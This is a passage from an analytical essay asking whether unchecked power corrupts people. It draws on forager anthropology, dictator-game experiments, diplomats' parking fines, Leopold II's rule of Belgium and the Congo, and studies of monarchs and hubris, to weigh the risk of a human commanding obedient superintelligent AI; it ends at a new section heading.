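The Arapaho of North America expected their chiefs to be forceful with white people and humble at home, and Boehm cites a report that the chiefs hated having to be humble.

Some leaders were surely modest and generous by nature. Many groups said they wanted leaders like that, and could pick one when they had a choice. But everyone in a band knew which qualities a leader was supposed to have, so an ambitious man could pretend to have them for years. His neighbours would have had little reason to care whether he was sincere as long as he kept behaving that way.

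When the checks failed, killers and frightening shamans often went on abusing people until somebody stopped them. But they had become frightening by being violent or threatening, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary hunter would have done if his neighbours could no longer resist him. To find that out, we would need to know how many men could have terrorised their band and chose not to, but anthropologists have had little reason to write about such men.

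Boehm reports that people in bands usually got along and seldom tested the group's limits, which is hard to explain by fear alone. Affection for relatives and a real belief in sharing must also have restrained them. But the evidence suggests that it was mostly other people who restrained the ambitious and the violent. These people weren't necessarily gentler than the men they restrained, and some of them bullied their wives, but they outnumbered any one man and he depended on them.

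## Does evolved restraint fail when the old checks are gone?

Members of a foraging band could mock a bully, leave him or kill him in his sleep. A commander whose machines grow his food and guard him would have much less to fear from other people. Some people conclude that so much power would overcome anyone's decency. Their argument has four premises.

1. For most of human evolution, anyone who exploited others ran a serious risk of punishment.
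2. Human restraint evolved alongside that risk, so it never had to be strong enough to hold people back by itself.
3. A commander would run almost no such risk.
4. Restraint without that risk is too weak to hold most people back.

If all four premises are true, most people would exploit others once they became commanders. But the premises don't explain why restraint would fail, and people often confuse two possible explanations.

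Evolved restraint could fail through evolutionary mismatch, which means that a trait works badly because conditions differ from those in which it evolved. A taste for sugar was useful to people who occasionally found honey, but it is bad for people who can get sugar whenever they want. Guilt and pity may similarly depend on cues that members of small bands met every day, such as a familiar face or a child crying nearby. A commander who ruins a province by typing a sentence meets none of these cues, so nothing would trigger pity, even in someone as capable of it as anyone else.

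The other explanation is opportunism. Suppose that people who behaved well under threat of punishment, but took more than their share when they were safe from it, left more children than people who always behaved well. Their descendants would have inherited this tendency. A commander who became a tyrant would then be doing what people evolved to do when no one can punish them.

If evolutionary mismatch is the problem, showing commanders the faces of the people they affect might restore their restraint, even if nobody can punish them. If people are opportunists, seeing those faces should help only if it makes commanders feel less safe. Mismatch could also make a commander kinder, because he might still fear the gossip of people who can no longer hurt him, as his ancestors had good reason to do.

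### The sincere revolutionary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a well-known account of the opportunism version in October 2008. He imagined a young revolutionary who sincerely believes that the tribe's rulers are corrupt and that everyone would be better off with him in charge. His sincerity helps him because people are imperfect liars, and a man who secretly wanted wives and meat might give himself away. Once he wins, he finds that he enjoys power. After all his work, it seems right to him that he should have several wives and that his children should get more than others. He never planned any of this, but he is descended from past revolutionaries who went through the same change and left many descendants.

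In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky calls the tendency to be corrupted by power "a specific biological adaptation". He argues that people who feel that seizing power would be best for the tribe should still not cheat to get it, because the adaptation would make them feel this way whether or not it was true. He adds that a well-designed AI would not have this adaptation. This offers little reassurance if the AI is obedient, because its human commander would still have it.

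Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the temptation to abuse power. He once imagined publishing a one-sided account of a reporter who had treated him unfairly, and felt a rush of pleasure at the thought that nobody would challenge him. He recognised this as that temptation, and the feeling faded within minutes.

Yudkowsky also pointed out a serious problem with his own explanation. He had thought of it before he learned how equal foraging bands tend to be, and a band of equals has no position of power to seize. Boehm's reports seem to make this problem worse, because a man who brought down a bully and took his place would have faced the same neighbours with the same weapons. A weaker version of Yudkowsky's idea might still hold. Some ancient groups may well have had chiefs, as Singh and Glowacki argue, and even in an equal band, the man who organised resistance to a bully might have gained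 some influence. But this is a much narrower basis for an adaptation than a long line of successful tyrants would be.

One reader objected that the story doesn't fit Hitler or Stalin. Both had nearly total power, used it to gain more power and hurt vaguely defined enemies, and showed little interest in the pleasures they could have had. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that people evolved to enjoy dominating their rivals and can still enjoy it when it brings them no extra children. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less informative. If a harem counts as evidence for the theory but the absence of one doesn't count against it, the theory predicts that rulers will abuse their power but not how.

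### A simple model of temptation

Some arithmetic makes the two versions easier to compare. Let *b* be what a person gains by exploiting someone, *p* the chance of punishment, *c* the cost of that punishment, and *g* the inner cost of doing wrong, such as guilt. Exploitation pays when

*b > p × c + g*

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 10, *c* is 30 and *g* is 3. In a band where *p* is 0.6, the right-hand side is 18 + 3 = 21, so the person holds back. If *p* drops to 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.3 + 3 = 3.3, and the person goes ahead. The two sides are equal when *p* is 7/30, or about 23%, so a band could let three offences in four go unpunished and still deter this person.

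In the band, the threat of punishment accounts for 18 of the 21 points. The person and the neighbours might still believe that conscience made the difference.

In the opportunism version, *g* was never more than 3, because people with a larger *g* would have passed up too many safe chances. In the mismatch version, *g* might have been 12 in the band and fallen to 3 because the victims are now out of sight. Either way, once *p* is zero, the person will hold back only if *g* is at least as large as *b*. The gain *b* might also shrink for someone who already has everything.

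### What people do when nobody will know who did it

Economists have tried to bring *p* close to zero with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with a stranger, who has no say and doesn't find out who the dictator is. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Engel in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the money.

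List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, found that these gifts depend heavily on what else the dictator is free to do, so they may be weaker evidence of a substantial *g* than they appear. In his experiment, students acting as dictators and their unseen partners each had $5, and the dictators had another $5. Some dictators could only give money away, while others could also take some of their partner's. In one version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

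| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| The same, with earned money | 6% | $1.00 taken |

When dictators in the game could take up to $5 of unearned money, at least half took $4.50 or more. When both players had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took. The groups were small, with only 24 dictators in the group that could only give, but other experiments support the main result. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's collection of studies in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found that dictators give less when they can also take.

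If the students gave because they cared how much their partners ended up with, the chance to steal should not have stopped them from giving. List suggests that people work out which norms apply partly from the options they have. Someone who can only give feels mean for giving nothing, but may feel decent for leaving the other player's money alone if they could have taken it. A commander could do far worse than rob someone, and might feel generous just for holding back.

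Other experiments keep the possible outcomes the same and change only who starts with the money. Flage combined 54 such comparisons. Dictators gave away 27.5% when the money started with them, but left the other player 35.5% when they had to take it from that player. The difference was larger when players had earned the money. Flage also describes an experiment in which most dictators chose a giving game over a taking game with identical payoffs, and would give up a good deal of money to avoid taking.

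People tend to feel that taking is worse than not giving. That feeling might help protect what people already own from a commander. It would help them less if the commander's machines produced nearly all new wealth and the commander didn't share it.

It is hard to tell how safe the dictators felt, because the other player could see their decisions but not who had made them. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, found that revealing the decision to the recipient made little difference. Whether the experimenter knows may matter more. In early studies that also hid each person's choice from the experimenter, giving fell by about half.

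Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects from experiments on many kinds of helpful behaviour. Being observed made people only slightly more helpful (r = 0.141, or about 2% of the variation between people). Some of the "observers" were only pictures of eyes, which probably lowers the average. The effect was stronger when other people could respond to what the participant did.

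Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, take the more cynical view that people mainly pursue their own interests as long as they can appear fair to others and even to themselves. If so, *g* is largely the loss of one's good opinion of oneself, and a person with a good enough excuse avoids it.

The temptations were also small, as in Bendahan and colleagues' games. Inner reluctance that outweighs $5 could still be far too weak to stop someone from taking over a country.

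### Could our ancestors ever be sure of getting away with it?

One theory is that people are generous to strangers because, in the past, nobody could be sure that selfishness would go unpunished. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* by simulating 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The agents met in pairs, some only once and others many times, and each agent had only an unreliable clue about which kind of pair it was in. In a typical set-up, each could give up 1 unit to give the other 3.

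The two possible mistakes have very different costs. An agent that is kind to someone it never meets again wastes 1. An agent that cheats a lasting partner gains 3 once but loses the rest of the partnership. Over ten rounds, two agents that keep cooperating earn 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 each, which is 17 more than the cheat gets. If *q* is the chance that a seemingly one-off meeting will turn out to be repeated, then kindness to a partner who returns favours pays when

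*17q > 1 − q*

This is true whenever *q* is more than 1/18, or about 6%.

The simulations gave similar results. When *q* was 16% and lasting partnerships averaged ten rounds, agents that believed they were in a one-off meeting evolved to cooperate 96% of the time, compared with 47% when *q* was 7%. Delton and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to acts that nobody seems to be watching, although they didn't simulate this. If they are right, *g* is partly a guard against misjudging *p*, and people may feel it even when they are quite sure they are safe.

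Whether restraint would survive in a commander depends on how it works. Delton and colleagues modelled two possibilities. In one, an agent judges the odds correctly but cooperates at its inherited rate, however strong the evidence that it will never meet the other agent again. In the other, an agent cooperates until that evidence passes a threshold. These agents evolved to require a lot of evidence, and still cooperated in about 60% of the meetings that were in fact one-off. But a commander with twenty years of evidence that nobody could punish him would probably be past any such threshold. Delton and colleagues think natural selection probably shaped people in both ways.

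They also mention evidence that people give more when they see stylised eyes, as if part of the mind mistook the picture for a witness. *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* describes a large online dictator game in which pictures of eyes made no significant difference to giving, and people gave most after seeing flowers.

In simulations by Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (*Super-additive cooperation*, 2024), repeated meetings did not sustain cooperation once agents could use a wider range of strategies, including giving more to a stingy partner and less to a generous one. Competition between groups didn't reliably sustain it either. The two together did, and agents then often evolved to cooperate within their own group and to be uncooperative with outsiders. People in an experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way. If human restraint evolved like this, it might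 hold even without punishment, but only towards people the commander sees as part of the same group.

Restraint could also have evolved because people choose their partners. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* lists partner choice among the main explanations of cooperation, along with repeated interaction and population structure. If hunters can sense who would betray them when it was safe to do so, they will hunt with people who wouldn't. Real scruples then benefit the people who have them, even if those people sometimes pass up a safe theft. Such scruples shouldn't vanish when the threat of punishment does.

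Yudkowsky's revolutionary is a difficult case for this argument because he would pass such a test honestly. His followers can judge what he is like today, but neither they nor he can know what he will want after he wins.

### Conscience learned at home

Much of *g* may be learned. People who grow up where cheating is shameful may still feel ashamed in a place where nobody would punish them. But *Rethinking spontaneous giving* points out that people have to notice that a new situation resembles the old one before they can apply a habit to it, and noticing this may take some effort. Commanding a superintelligent AI would resemble very little that a person had done before.

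Parking by United Nations diplomats in New York provided an unusually good test outside the laboratory. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied diplomats from 149 countries. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore their fines, and in about five years they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had none.

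Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to have more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel estimate that going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's would reduce unpaid tickets by about 80%. The tickets got little press coverage in the diplomats' home countries, and Fisman and Miguel found no sign that early offenders had shorter postings, though some diplomats may still have feared trouble at home. Many diplomats seem to have obeyed a rule that nobody was enforcing because they had learned at home to obey such rules.

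Punishment still had a larger effect than upbringing. When the city began confiscating the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, violations fell by about 98%.

Diplomats also broke the rules more often the longer they stayed. The proportional increase was steepest among those from less corrupt countries, who started from a low level. This could mean that impunity gradually weakens conscience. But the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel allowed for lasting differences between individual diplomats, so the evidence is only suggestive. Conscience may also restrain people more from serious crimes than from minor offences such as blocking a driveway.

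### Does concern grow with the number of victims?

People whose conscience stops them from harming one person may still be willing to harm a million. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people's feelings barely respond to large numbers, an effect he calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 experiment by Slovic and his colleagues, people valued saving 4,500 refugees more when their camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In a 2007 experiment, people donated about twice as much after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions.

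The 2007 finding has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no sign of the effect. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had found only a tiny average advantage for identified victims (r = 0.05). The refugee result may show that people care about what share of a problem they solve, which is different from being numb to large numbers. Cameron and Payne found that people felt less for eight children than for one only when they expected to be asked for money. They may have held back feelings that would have cost them money to act on.

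Even if concern never shrinks as the number of victims rises, it may grow more slowly than the gain from exploiting them. Suppose, again for illustration, that a ruler whom nobody can punish gains 1 from each person exploited, and that the guilt from exploiting *n* people is 3 × √*n*. Exploiting one person brings a gain of 1 and guilt of 3, so the ruler refrains. With nine people, the gain and the guilt are equal. With 10,000, the gain is 10,000 and the guilt is only 300, so guilt no longer restrains the ruler. Nobody knows how guilt really grows at that scale, but the gain would eventually outweigh any guilt that kept falling further behind it.

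Distance may weaken concern too. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 65% of participants went up to the highest shock when the supposed victim was in another room, but only 30% did when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. Participants were following orders, and some doubted that the shocks were real, so the experiments can't show how often a commander would give such orders. But the results suggest that closeness to a victim can strengthen restraint without any threat of punishment, as the mismatch version predicts.

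### Which premises hold?

The first premise is fairly well supported for small nomadic bands, but less so for any larger ancient groups that had chiefs. The second is plausible, but partner choice could have favoured scruples that work without any threat of punishment, and culture can add others. The third is true of a commander who need not fear losing power or being punished for using it. Whether obedient AI would make anyone that secure is a separate question.

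The fourth claim goes beyond the evidence. In these games and in New York, some people took what they could and others took nothing. The proportions depended on their options, who had earned the money and where they had grown up. None of them faced a temptation nearly as large as commanding a superintelligent AI, so nobody can say whether most people would fail.

But a single commander could be dangerous even if most people would show restraint. When both players had worked for their money in List's experiment, 13 of the 47 dictators still took some of their partner's pay, though they could gain at most $5.

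## What does history show about rulers with few checks?

Evidence about great power has to come from people who held it. Arguments about them usually begin with famous tyrants such as Caligula, Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, but these cases, like the notorious ones Acton cited, can't show how often power makes people monstrous.

One problem with the historical evidence is that we remember the worst rulers best. Far more people know something about Caligula, who ruled Rome for less than four years, than about Antoninus Pius, who ruled it for twenty-three years without much drama. Many of the surviving stories about emperors also come from writers who hated them.

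People don't come to rule by chance either. An Ottoman prince who took the throne and had his brothers strangled may have been ruthless all along. But he may also have expected his brothers to kill him if he let them live. Many rulers were in similar danger. Rome had more than twenty emperors in the fifty years after 235, and nearly all of them died violently. An emperor who executed a general may have been cruel, or he may have judged correctly that the general was a threat. Insecurity may or may not explain most of history's abuses, but it makes any single story hard to interpret.

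A better comparison would keep the ruler the same and change only the checks. One case from the late nineteenth century comes close to this.

### One king, two countries

Leopold II became king of the Belgians in 1865. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a central African territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2007) treats this as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because one man ruled both countries at once.

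In Belgium, Leopold inherited a constitution and an elected parliament. He resented these limits and used what power he had, twice removing cabinets whose policies he disliked. But he also supported reforms. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 he backed a large programme of road and railway building to relieve unemployment. Three years later he supported a law that banned children under twelve from working and limited older children to twelve hours a day.

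Leopold never set foot in the Congo. He ruled it through hired officers and an armed force called the Force Publique, whose men earned low wages and relied on commissions for the wealth they delivered to the king. They made villagers gather rubber, and they beat, maimed or killed people who missed their quotas. Soldiers cut off the right hands of the dead to prove that they had killed rebels. Because they were rewarded for hands, they soon began cutting them off people who had not rebelled, including children. Bueno de Mesquita puts the deaths at as many as ten million, but nobody had counted the population beforehand, so any total is very uncertain.

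Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, helped expose the system after noticing that riches came out of the Congo while little except weapons went in. In 1908 Leopold reluctantly gave up the territory to the Belgian state, which ruled it less brutally.

Leopold supported limits on child labour in Belgium during the same years that he grew rich from the mutilation of children in the Congo. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that power simply made him a bad man. If owning the Congo had hardened him towards people in general, Belgians should have suffered too, unless their parliament protected them.

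However, the two countries differed in more than their checks. The Congolese were distant foreigners whom Leopold never had to meet, and like many Europeans of his time he may have thought them inferior. Bueno de Mesquita responds to the point about racism by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the independent Congo from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, yet he also stole on a vast scale and had many of his subjects killed. His case shows that a ruler of the Congo could be brutal without being racist, but racism may still have contributed to Leopold's brutality. Mobutu had also seized power, so he may have been unusually ruthless from the start.

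The evidence that Leopold was good for Belgium is also weaker than it looks. Bueno de Mesquita credits Leopold with speeding up economic growth, measured by energy use. But in Bueno de Mesquita's equation, energy use grew by about 4% a year outside Leopold's reign and only about 2% a year during it. Belgium became richer under Leopold, but this calculation does not show that he caused it.

### Whose support does a ruler need?

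Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast with a theory he developed with several colleagues. He writes in *Dateline Congo* that how well leaders govern depends on "how many people a leader has to keep happy". He calls a ruler's essential supporters the *winning coalition*. They come from a larger group, the *selectorate*, whose members have some say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the coalition.

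A ruler can reward supporters with private gifts, such as cash or a monopoly, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Suppose that a water system would cost $50 million and be worth $100 to each person. A general who depends on 1,000 officers can please them just as much by giving each one $100, which costs only $100,000. A president who depends on a million voters would have to give away $100 million, so the water system is cheaper. In general, if a public good costs *C* and is worth *v* to each person, it is the cheaper way to please *W* supporters when

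*W × v > C*

In this example, that happens once the ruler needs more than 500,000 supporters. Neither ruler has to care whether anyone else has clean water.

A ruler can replace supporters more easily when the selectorate is large. If a million people would take an officer's place, he risks losing his privileges for good by backing a rival. He will therefore stay loyal for less money, and the general can keep the rest. Bueno de Mesquita adds that autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first couple of years, but less likely after that. A new dictator may therefore behave well until his position is secure.

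A ruler could spend the leftover money on the public. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats with a sense of civic duty, but he thinks such people are rare. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using broader measures of development than growth. Democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to exceed any given standard of long-term benevolence. Some autocracies grew very fast, but Millemaci attributes this mostly to the regimes' own interests.

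Leopold's Belgium fits the theory only loosely. Early in his reign, just 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, yet the law of 1889 protected women and children, who could not. Fear of unrest may have prompted the law, since strikes and riots had spread through industrial Belgium in 1886. A ruler sometimes has to satisfy people who have no formal say because they can stop work or burn down a factory.

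The theory also assumes that all leaders want first to stay in power and then to control as much money as they can. It can explain why a selfish ruler might govern well, but it can't show how many rulers would have held back even if nothing had forced them to.

### Did parliaments protect countries from bad kings?

The economists Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer make a much larger comparison in *History's Masters* (2025), which covers more than 300 European reigns between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They asked how much a monarch's ability mattered to the country, and whether it mattered less when a parliament limited what the monarch could do. Most of these monarchs inherited their thrones, so they had not needed to defeat rivals for them.

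The ratings came from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded monarchs' intellect in 1913. He classed each monarch as capable, incapable or in between, and also graded the condition of their countries on a three-point scale. He may have thought a king was clever because the kingdom had done well, so Ottinger and Voigtländer needed differences in ability that were unrelated to how the country was doing. They found them in royal family trees.

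Royals often married their relatives, and inbreeding raises the risk of inherited disorders. Geneticists measure inbreeding as the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. That chance is 6.25% for the child of first cousins and 25% for the child of a brother and sister. It was 25.36% for Charles II of Spain, who did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and the rest came from generations of earlier marriages between relatives.

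Royal families didn't know that inbreeding was harmful, so it worked a little like a lottery that gave some countries abler heirs than others. A king might still have married his niece because his country was in trouble, and the trouble could have lasted into their child's reign. So Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding from earlier generations, and the results were similar.

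An increase of one standard deviation in a monarch's ability, a little less than the step between two of Woods's grades, enlarged a country's territory by about 16% over a reign and its urban population by about 14%. More capable monarchs took part in fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles.

To find out whether parliaments made a difference, Ottinger and Voigtländer rated how far each country had limited its rulers in the years before a reign began. The same increase in ability raised territory by about 14% and urban population by about 16% where the limits were weak, but had no detectable effect where they were substantial. In England, for example, a monarch's ability mattered about as much as in France or Spain until 1600, and then stopped mattering.

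The result for limited monarchs is less certain than the others, because inbreeding is a weak statistical tool for studying them separately. But a simpler comparison, which uses inbreeding directly instead of ability, gives the same pattern. Countries also didn't get parliaments at random, so something else about the countries that had them may have made their kings matter less.

Woods graded rulers on ability and deliberately left morals out. A king who captured his neighbours' cities counts as a success, whatever the people in those cities thought of him. Ottinger and Voigtländer's results therefore can't show whether ruling made anyone worse. They do suggest that a country with an unchecked ruler depends heavily on what that ruler is like, and that a parliament can make this matter less. This protects the country from an incompetent monarch, but it may also prevent a gifted one from achieving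 much.

Ottinger and Voigtländer cite similar evidence from modern times. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, and found that economic growth changed particularly strongly after the deaths of autocrats.

### Do rulers get worse the longer they stay?

If power gradually corrupts people, rulers should govern worse the longer they stay in office. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) tested a version of this idea in *The Dictator Effect* by estimating how economic growth changed with a ruler's years in office. They used annual figures from 1960 to 2009 for 58 countries in Africa and the Near East, and allowed for investment, trade, schooling, population growth and lasting differences between countries.

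Each extra year a ruler spent in office was associated with annual growth about 0.13 percentage points lower. Over twenty years, that adds up to about 2.6 points, more than these countries' average growth of 1.56% a year. Inflation also rose with time in office, and political institutions became less democratic. Adding Latin American countries reduced the estimated effect on growth to about 0.09 points per year in office.

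Papaioannou and van Zanden found no harm to growth in oil-producing countries, perhaps because oil prices mattered more there than anything the ruler did. They also found no effect in countries with a long history as states, which may have had stronger institutions. A ruler's character would presumably get worse in those countries too, which suggests that the harm depends on the country's circumstances as well as the ruler.

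The study can't establish that long rule caused the decline. Its statistical method accounts for the possibility that slow growth affected investment or trade, but not for the possibility that it affected years in office. Luck could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose a new president takes over just before several excellent harvests. The good years help him stay in power, then harvests return to normal and growth slows. He appears to have become a worse ruler, although he did nothing differently. Presidents who began with bad harvests may have lost power before a recovery could offset his decline in the data.

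The decline could also have causes other than a change in character. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that a ruler who expects to collect taxes for thirty more years has a reason not to ruin the taxpayers, while an old or threatened ruler may take whatever he can. They also think that long-serving dictators receive worse and worse information. In the published version (2014), they add that winning and keeping power may change a dictator's personality. Measures of growth and inflation can't distinguish between these explanations.

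### Is hubris an illness?

David Owen, who trained as a neurologist and was Britain's foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, has tried to describe such a personality change in medical terms. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a disorder called hubris syndrome, based on the lives of American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous century. They believe it develops only after someone has held substantial power for some time.

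Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, sets out their criteria. There are 14 symptoms, and a leader must have at least three. Nine of the symptoms overlap with recognised personality disorders. At least one has to come from the other five:

- treating one's own interests as identical to those of the nation or organisation
- speaking in the third person or using the royal "we"
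- being certain of eventual vindication in court
- being restless, reckless and impulsive
- being so sure that a plan is morally right that practicality, cost and results no longer seem to matter

Owen and Davidson did not apply the label to every leader. According to Hektoen International, Owen excluded Truman, Eisenhower, Ford and Reagan, and he thought Theodore Roosevelt had some hubristic traits but also bipolar disorder. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen said that hubris is essential to taking risks, and that leaders need a steady person close to them who will hold them back.

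Researchers then looked for signs of the syndrome in how three British prime ministers answered questions in parliament. Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair supposedly met the criteria, and John Major did not. Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) reports that Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did. But they did so throughout their time in office, so the difference may reflect personality or style rather than an effect of power. Other changes in their language did seem to follow the periods when they behaved most hubristically.

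The Maudsley Philosophy Group's *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* covers only three politicians, and its test is partly circular. Using the royal "we" is a symptom of the syndrome, so people who meet the criteria may well say "we" more often. Owen was also one of the researchers.

*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) applied the same idea to 454 short, mostly unprepared parliamentary replies and remarks by four prime ministers. The table shows how often the leaders used "we" rather than "I".

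| Prime minister and term | "I" and "we" pronouns counted | Share that were "we" |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, first | 57 | 42% |
| Viktor Orbán, second | 203 | 57% |
| Viktor Orbán, third | 229 | 54% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, first | 26 | 23% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, second | 84 | 54% |
| Péter Medgyessy | 58 | 31% |
| Gordon Bajnai | 42 | 38% |

Both men who served more than once said "we" more in their second term, which fits the idea of gradual change better than the British results do. But Gyurcsány's first-term figure comes from only 26 pronouns. Orbán spent eight years out of office between his first two terms and came back with a far larger majority, which might be a good reason to say "we" more often. His share also didn't rise again in his third term, as it probably should have if the syndrome kept getting worse with power.

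The larger difficulty is showing that the syndrome is a separate condition. Selten wants psychiatrists to consider recognising it, but admits that powerful people are very unlikely to let anyone examine them. Without examinations, nobody can check whether two psychiatrists would reach the same diagnosis, or easily tell the syndrome apart from lifelong narcissism. Selten argues that most affected leaders must have been different earlier, because it is hard to win elections while showing contempt for everyone. That seems doubtful, since plenty of people can hide their contempt during a campaign.

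It is unclear whether the symptoms go away. If they appeared with power and faded without it, that would be much better evidence that power had caused them. In a 2010 lecture, *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, Owen said that the syndrome tends to fade as a person loses power. Selten knows of no systematic study of this but thinks that the lack of self-criticism often persists.

The safest conclusion is that some leaders seem to become more arrogant in office. Calling this a disorder adds little and might let a leader blame an illness for his decisions. According to the British Psychological Society, even Owen and Davidson place most of their immediate hope in political measures, such as limiting presidents to two terms.

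### When rulers don't know what they are doing

Some of the worst disasters under dictators came from plans they expected to succeed. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward to industrialise China quickly. Selten gives estimates that it killed between 15 and 55 million people. Yet Bueno de Mesquita, a harsh critic of dictators, thinks Mao wanted to improve the lives of the poor.

False reports made the famine much worse. Local officials wanted to impress their superiors and feared punishment for lacking enthusiasm, so they claimed enormous harvests, and the state based its share on those claims. For example, using invented figures, imagine a district that grows 100 tonnes of grain, needs 65 to feed itself, and owes the state 30% of its harvest. If officials report the harvest honestly, the state takes 30 tonnes and leaves 70, which is enough. If they claim 200 tonnes, the state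 takes 60 and leaves 40, which is 25 tonnes less than the district needs to feed itself.

Something similar happened in the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted to catch up with the United States in meat production. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party chief in the Ryazan region, promised to triple its deliveries within a year. Local officials kept the promise by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals and by buying livestock from other regions. Khrushchev rewarded Larionov with high honours. The next year deliveries collapsed because too few animals were left, and Larionov killed himself.

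Papaioannou and van Zanden draw on the economist Ronald Wintrobe's idea of the dictator's dilemma. People are afraid to bring a dictator bad news, so he can't tell how the country is doing or who is loyal. Knowing this, he trusts his ministers less and may replace them with relatives or flatterers, who tell him even less. His decisions could therefore get worse every year even if he becomes no crueller.

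But a ruler's ignorance can be his own fault. In the summer of 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of other critics, which gave officials even more reason to lie. Mao may not have wanted the famine, but he punished a man who tried to warn him about it. Good information would probably have saved the cows in Ryazan, but it would have done less for the Congolese, since Leopold went on profiting for years after missionaries began reporting what his soldiers were doing.

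### What Washington's refusal can prove

George Washington is the usual counterexample to Acton. In 1783, while he commanded the American army, some of his unpaid officers talked of defying Congress, and he persuaded them not to. That December he resigned his command and went home to his farm. He later served two terms as president and chose not to seek a third, though he would very likely have won.

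If Washington gave up power that he could have kept, power does not corrupt everyone, but how much he could have kept is less clear. To rule by force in 1783, he would have needed to control thirteen states with their own militias, using an army whose soldiers wanted to be paid and discharged. He may have been principled and also judged his chances accurately. Giving up power also made him one of the most admired men in the world, and he cared a great deal about his reputation. A commander whom nobody dared to criticise would have much less of this incentive to give up power.

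Washington's case also has a selection problem. Congress had given him the army partly because its members trusted him to obey civilians. People also remember him because few victorious generals have given up power as he did, just as they remember Caligula because he was so bad. Washington's example shows that such restraint is possible, but not how common it is.

Washington also held power over enslaved people, and he kept it until he died. More than 300 enslaved people were living at his Mount Vernon estate at his death. During his presidency he lived in Philadelphia, where state law let enslaved people claim their freedom after six months' residence, so he sent his household slaves out of the state from time to time to stop them from qualifying. One of them, Ona Judge, escaped in 1796, the same year he published his farewell address announcing that he would not run again. He spent years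 trying to get her back. His will freed the people he himself owned, but only after his wife's death.

The man who refused to rule his fellow citizens as a king kept almost complete control over people who could not vote or sue him. He was far less brutal than Leopold, but both men treated people who could resist them much better than people who could not, as law and custom allowed.

### Which reading of Acton fits best?

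The reading of "power corrupts" that concerns the ruler's position has the best support of the four. Leopold governed Belgium, where he had to answer to a parliament, very differently from the Congo, and European monarchs' personal qualities seem to have mattered much less where parliaments limited them. But the lack of checks in the Congo allowed Leopold to behave as he did without forcing him to, since he didn't need rubber money to remain king of Belgium.

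That choice also fits the idea that power reveals people, as do Washington's two kinds of power. The evidence that power changes people is weaker. Long-serving rulers often did worse, but bad information, old age or luck could explain much of that, and the studies of hubris cover only a handful of politicians. These comparisons hardly test whether power attracts bad people, since most of the monarchs inherited their thrones.

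Leopold II of Belgium inherited his throne, but he had to seek out the Congo. He had first tried and failed to acquire colonies in several other parts of the world, so he probably wanted a colony's wealth long before he had the power to take it.

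## Which checks on a ruler would obedient superintelligent AI remove?

Leopold needed officers to run the Congo, soldiers to terrorise its people and villagers to gather the rubber. A commander with obedient superintelligent AI might need nobody, but AI would end some kinds of dependence on other people sooner, or more certainly, than others.

Little of this has happened yet. In late 2026, every government still relies on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. But people already let machines decide where to invest, whom to hire and how to engage military targets, as Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues note in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

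### Soldiers and police who can refuse

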